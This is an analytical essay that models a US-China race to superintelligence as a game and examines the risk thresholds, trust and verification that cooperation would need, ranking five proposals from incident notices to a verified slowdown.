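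Suppose that two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to restrain themselves. If both restrain, each gets 0. A state that races alone and avoids disaster gains W, and the state it leaves behind loses D. A catastrophe costs each of them L. If both race evenly and nothing goes wrong, neither gains on the other, so the result is again 0. The risk of catastrophe is p1 if one state races and p2 if both do. Each state's average payoff is then:

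| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 0 | −(1 − p1)D − p1L |
| It races | (1 − p1)W − p1L | −p2L |

A state that is sure its rival will show restraint compares the two entries on the left. Restraint is better if (1 − p1)W − p1L < 0, which means p1 > W/(W + L). With W = D = 10 and L = 100, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9 percent.

These numbers are only illustrative. The threshold depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe seems compared with the prize, so two officials could agree on the probability of catastrophe and still disagree about restraint. If L were 1,000, the threshold would fall to about 1 percent. Don Beyer, an American congressman quoted by Wasil and Durgin, said that even a one in a thousand chance of AI ending humanity was too large to ignore. To give up the race at those odds, a government would have to consider catastrophe about a thousand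 times as bad as winning is good.

Below the threshold, a rival's promise of restraint makes no difference. If p1 is 5 percent and p2 is 10 percent, racing against a state that restrains is worth 4.5, compared with 0 for restraining too. Racing is also better if the other side races. As in the prisoner's dilemma, both states therefore race and end up with −10, although both would have preferred mutual restraint.

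Above the threshold, each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but may still want to race if the other races. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma" of this kind, because it would be so dangerous that a state would not want to race if it were confident its rival would hold back.

### How concern lowers the trust required

Let q be the chance that the other side complies. When p1 is 10 percent and p2 is 15 percent, racing alone is worth −1, being left behind is worth −19, and a race between both is worth −15. The average payoff is then −19(1 − q) for restraint and −q − 15(1 − q) for racing. Restraint is better only if q exceeds 4(1 − q), which means q must be above 0.80.

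| Risk if one races / both race | Racing alone | Being left behind | Both racing | Trust needed (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 10% | 4.5 | −14.5 | −10 | No level is enough |
| 10% / 15% | −1 | −19 | −15 | Above 0.80 |
| 15% / 20% | −6.5 | −23.5 | −20 | Above 0.35 |

Raising the risk by five percentage points more than halves the trust required. Verification is still necessary, because even a government that believes the highest figures in the table will race if it is sure that the other side is cheating (−20 is better than −23.5). If a second racer always adds five points to the risk, p1 must be above 50 percent for restraint to be the better choice whatever the rival does.

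Fear of the rival, by contrast, raises the trust an agreement needs. Suppose being left behind counts as a loss of 50 instead of 10, as it might for leaders who think the other side wants to destroy their political system. At risks of 15 and 20 percent, the trust needed then rises from 0.35 to about 0.85.

The results also depend on how much danger the second racer adds. Conitzer (2026) examines this in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, using a similar game about AI that designs its own successors. If each project adds its own risk, a state that considers its own project too dangerous should stay out whatever the other state does. If a second project adds no risk, because the technology is either safe for everyone or fatal for everyone, a state might as well join a race that has already begun.

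Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one neighbour lights a candle, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. They could end up in this absurd position through habit, if they had always lit small candles and only large ones were now on sale. Conitzer thinks the truth about AI probably lies between the two extremes.

With the payoffs used here and a p1 of 10 percent, how confident each side must be that the other will comply depends heavily on how much risk a second racer adds. If a second racer adds no risk, each side needs to be more than 90 percent sure. If each project has its own independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, p2 is 19 percent, and restraint is better as long as there is any chance that the rival will comply. Chinese and American scientists could study the added risk together without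 settling how likely catastrophe is overall.

### Why the trailing state may need more persuading

The game treats the two states as equals, but China is behind in AI. If both sides freeze their AI where it is, China stays behind, so mutual restraint might be worth −3 to Beijing instead of 0. Beijing's threshold would then rise from 9 to about 12 percent. At risks of 15 and 20 percent, it would need to be at least 50 percent sure of American compliance, up from 35 percent.

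A ceiling on capability that let China catch up would have the opposite effect. If Beijing valued catching up at 3, its threshold would fall to about 6 percent. If Washington valued its lead at 3, losing that lead would raise its threshold to 12 percent. The terms of a deal can therefore change which government needs more persuading.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model in their preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In the model, a state that pauses still develops AI, but more slowly and safely. If both states pause, the leader will probably still win, so it gains little by racing, while the laggard will probably lose and is therefore more tempted to cut corners.

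In a winner-takes-all race where the leader has a 73 percent chance of winning an equal contest, their formula gives the two sides very different thresholds for pausing. With their lower setting for technological uncertainty, the leader will match a pause if a catastrophe would be at least 0.4 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. The laggard will match a pause only if a catastrophe would be at least about 2.8 times as bad. Between those values, the laggard would race even if the leader paused, so the leader would race too. A leader that was further ahead might pause even while the laggard raced, an outcome they call "Subversion".

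Two of the co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the paper's model suggests a ban would not be easy. The paper says the room for a pause currently appears limited.

A trailing state that expects to lose may have less reason to race. If China had only a one in four chance of winning a safe race, at risks of 15 and 20 percent it would do slightly better by staying out, even if America raced. Beijing's behaviour suggests it rates its chances higher.

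### Factions, companies and different beliefs

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that states are not single players. Officials have careers and budgets to protect, and an American president has to think about elections. In China, the internet regulator might favour a limit that the economic planners oppose. The beliefs that matter are then those of whoever can approve or block the deal, and they may differ greatly from the average expert's.

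Private companies build most AI, so a government could sign an agreement in good faith while one of its companies kept developing it in secret. The other side might still hold the government responsible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

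In the game, both governments also have the same estimates of the risks. Suppose instead that Washington puts them at 15 and 20 percent, while Beijing puts them at 5 and 10. Beijing then races whatever Washington does. If Washington knows this, it expects −23.5 from restraint and −20 from racing, so it races too, despite seeing a one in five chance of catastrophe. Both governments therefore need to be concerned, because the less worried one determines the outcome.

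Nobody outside the two leaderships knows either government's real estimate. Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent of whom saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale. With the illustrative payoffs, perhaps half the field would be near or above the threshold. But the researchers were estimating the overall danger, while p1 is the danger if only one state races. They also don't decide policy in Washington or Beijing.

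### Five proposals, ranked by the belief they need

Most proposals for cooperation require much less than giving up the AI race. The proposals below are ordered by how seriously both governments would have to take AI risk, not by how easy they would be to negotiate.

| Proposal | What both governments must believe | Main remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | AI accidents happen and can look like attacks | Secrets contained in the warning |
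| Exchange of test methods | Some AI abilities are dangerous enough to test for | The methods can help a rival improve its models |
| Limits on military use | A machine's mistake could start or widen a war | Outsiders can't easily check who made a decision |
| Agreed red lines | Some systems are too dangerous even for the country that builds them | Each side may draw the line where it suits its own models |
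| Verified slowdown | Racing is a bad choice even if the other side stops | Hidden chips and secret research |

A government can want to be notified of AI incidents even if it considers extinction impossible, because AI agents have already broken into real systems. The obstacles are practical, such as deciding what counts as an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether the term includes a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that a conversation about how each country sees the risks was the "low-hanging fruit".

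Exchanging test methods requires a little more belief, since testing costs money. Chinese and American documents already show much of the common ground. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 policy and company documents from the two countries. It finds at least moderate overlap on every major risk it tracks except privacy, and strong agreement on matters such as the transparency and reliability of AI systems. But an official can want reliable AI without fearing a catastrophe. The comparison also relies on documents collected in April 2024, including an executive order by Joe Biden that Washington has since rescinded.

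Governments can agree to limit military uses of AI without sharing a view of superintelligence. A general who thinks AGI is a fantasy may still worry that software will mistake a training flight for an attack. If the two presidents did agree in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions, as the American treasury secretary claims, they didn't need to agree on the probability of extinction. Such a promise would be hard to verify, though, because the satellites used to count missiles can't show whether a person or a program chose a target.

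Some red lines demand more of governments than others. Neither government wants terrorists to learn how to make a biological weapon, so banning AI that teaches them requires little sacrifice. Banning AI that improves itself would need far more conviction, because self-improvement may be the quickest way to win the AI race. The scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety said in 2023 that crossing a red line should lead to the "immediate termination" of a system and all its copies. Beijing could not accept that rule without reconsidering its support for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

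A verified slowdown is the only listed proposal that requires the full calculation in the game. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Working together without helping the rival

Governments also have to consider the risks of cooperating. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examine whether cooperation on four kinds of work would advance dangerous capabilities, help one side catch up, expose secrets or create an opportunity for sabotage. They consider shared protocols and research on verification safer than shared infrastructure or evaluations.

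Protocols are relatively safe to share because they mostly record what both sides already know. A shared definition of an AI incident, for example, need not reveal anything about a laboratory's best model. Evaluations are riskier because testers try to get the best performance out of a model, and the techniques they use can also make it more useful. Researchers found, for instance, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks. A government that shared such a technique for testing would also be showing its rival how to improve a model's performance.

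Officials can reduce this problem by sharing the software that runs tests while keeping their most sensitive questions and techniques private. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's use of British testing software is a modest example. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) compares such work to cooperation between Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share safety information. The comparison is a little optimistic because neither company regards the other as a military threat.

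Nuclear history offers a closer comparison. In the early 1960s, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for electronic locks on nuclear weapons. American officials later refused to help Chinese scientists with the same kind of device. The United States could therefore help an enemy make its weapons safer, but it did not always do so.

In joint research on verification, one side might hide a flaw in a monitoring device and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find weaknesses. Verification matters mainly for the most demanding agreements, but the research requires little shared belief, so the two countries could begin it long before either was willing to slow down.

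### What inspectors could check

To verify a slowdown, inspectors would have to find the existing AI chips, follow new ones from the factory, and watch how people use them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that inspectors could manage chips in registered data centres, because they could cut the power as a last resort. Following new chips also looks feasible, because only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and only one makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

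Finding hidden chips is the hard part. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings. It searched only for large sites, so governments with spies and access to power records could do better. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. As training methods improve, a dangerous model may need fewer chips, so a secret project could move into an ordinary-looking building.

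Koopmanschap and Barten list export controls on AI chips as one way to keep new chips from unmonitored users. The American controls that make Beijing distrust safety arguments could therefore help enforce an agreement. But China would be very unlikely to accept controls that applied only to it.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that AI advances through better algorithms as well as chips, and discusses a draft agreement that would restrict both research and hardware. Inspectors can count machines, but research is harder to check because a new training method may be short enough to send by email.

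Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, admit that many of the ideal verification tools are not yet technically feasible, but argue that physical inspections can often substitute for them. The United States and China would then have to let each other's inspectors into their data centres, which both countries' security services would probably resist.

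A pause could also become harder to enforce the longer it lasted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that stop advancing their AI while their stock of chips continues to grow. With more computing power, a country that cheated could surpass the most advanced AI from before the pause sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. In the model, an agreement holds only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains by cooperating.

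In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind initially needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. Under these assumptions:

- cooperation can last until about month 19
- verified safety research by both sides extends it to about month 25
- halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about month 32
- doubling that cost rules out an agreement from the start

Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and the results depend on assumed national payoffs. Even so, the example should concern the AI Futures Project, which proposes a five-year US-China pause. Gan's condition also implies that the more each government fears a catastrophe, the more it gains from cooperation and the more it will pay for inspectors.

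According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the closest existing model for an AI agreement may be START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear weapons. START had detailed technical rules and strong verification. Russia later suspended its part in a successor treaty and accused Washington of breaking it. Even a treaty with strong verification depends on each side wanting to continue.

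### Beijing, Washington or verification?

People who consider Beijing the bottleneck can argue that no inspection system will help while Chinese leaders think the risk is low. Beijing has not yet held back a frontier model, and as the trailing power it may need stronger convictions than Washington. Critics of a moratorium also point to Chinese ambitions. Roussel and colleagues describe how the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think-tank, cited Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu's plan to invest over $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence. On this view, American restraint would give China an advantage.

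But a company's plans are poor evidence of what the Chinese state would accept in exchange for American restraint. Washington has never publicly offered a mutual limit on frontier models, so Beijing has never had to accept or refuse one.

The best argument for seeing Washington as the bottleneck is that the leading country can slow down at less risk to its position, yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after Shenzhen that American labs must keep their lead, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. American voters don't seem to be the obstacle. In a poll that Roussel and colleagues cite, 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites a report that technology lobbyists appear to have reversed a push for regulation in Congress by arguing that strict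 rules would give America's lead to China. If so, American politicians' beliefs about China matter as much as their beliefs about AI.

Washington's position may be changing. Trump said after Shenzhen that both he and Xi wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. That willingness could disappear if China caught up, which is when Beijing might find a limit easiest to accept.

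Others say that neither capital's beliefs matter much without verification, since states may cooperate only if they can check each other's compliance. The game supports this view in the case of a slowdown. At risks of 10 and 15 percent, each side needs to be more than 80 percent sure that the other will comply, and a summit promise between rivals is unlikely to make them that sure. The argument is weaker for incident notices and shared tests, which are useful even if the other side sometimes cheats.

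It also understates how much verification depends on politics. Governments decide how many inspectors to admit and how much to spend on monitoring tools. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the two countries begin by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and what their systems can do. That would prepare for later inspections and help each side judge whether the other was close to something catastrophic.

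The most immediate obstacle to a slowdown seems to be Washington's refusal to offer one, because the United States is ahead in AI and has more room to move first. An offer would not be enough if Chinese leaders thought the risk was too low to justify slowing down. But an American offer of equal limits and mutual inspections would at least help show how high they think the risk is, since they would have to choose between keeping AI under human control and a chance to win the race.
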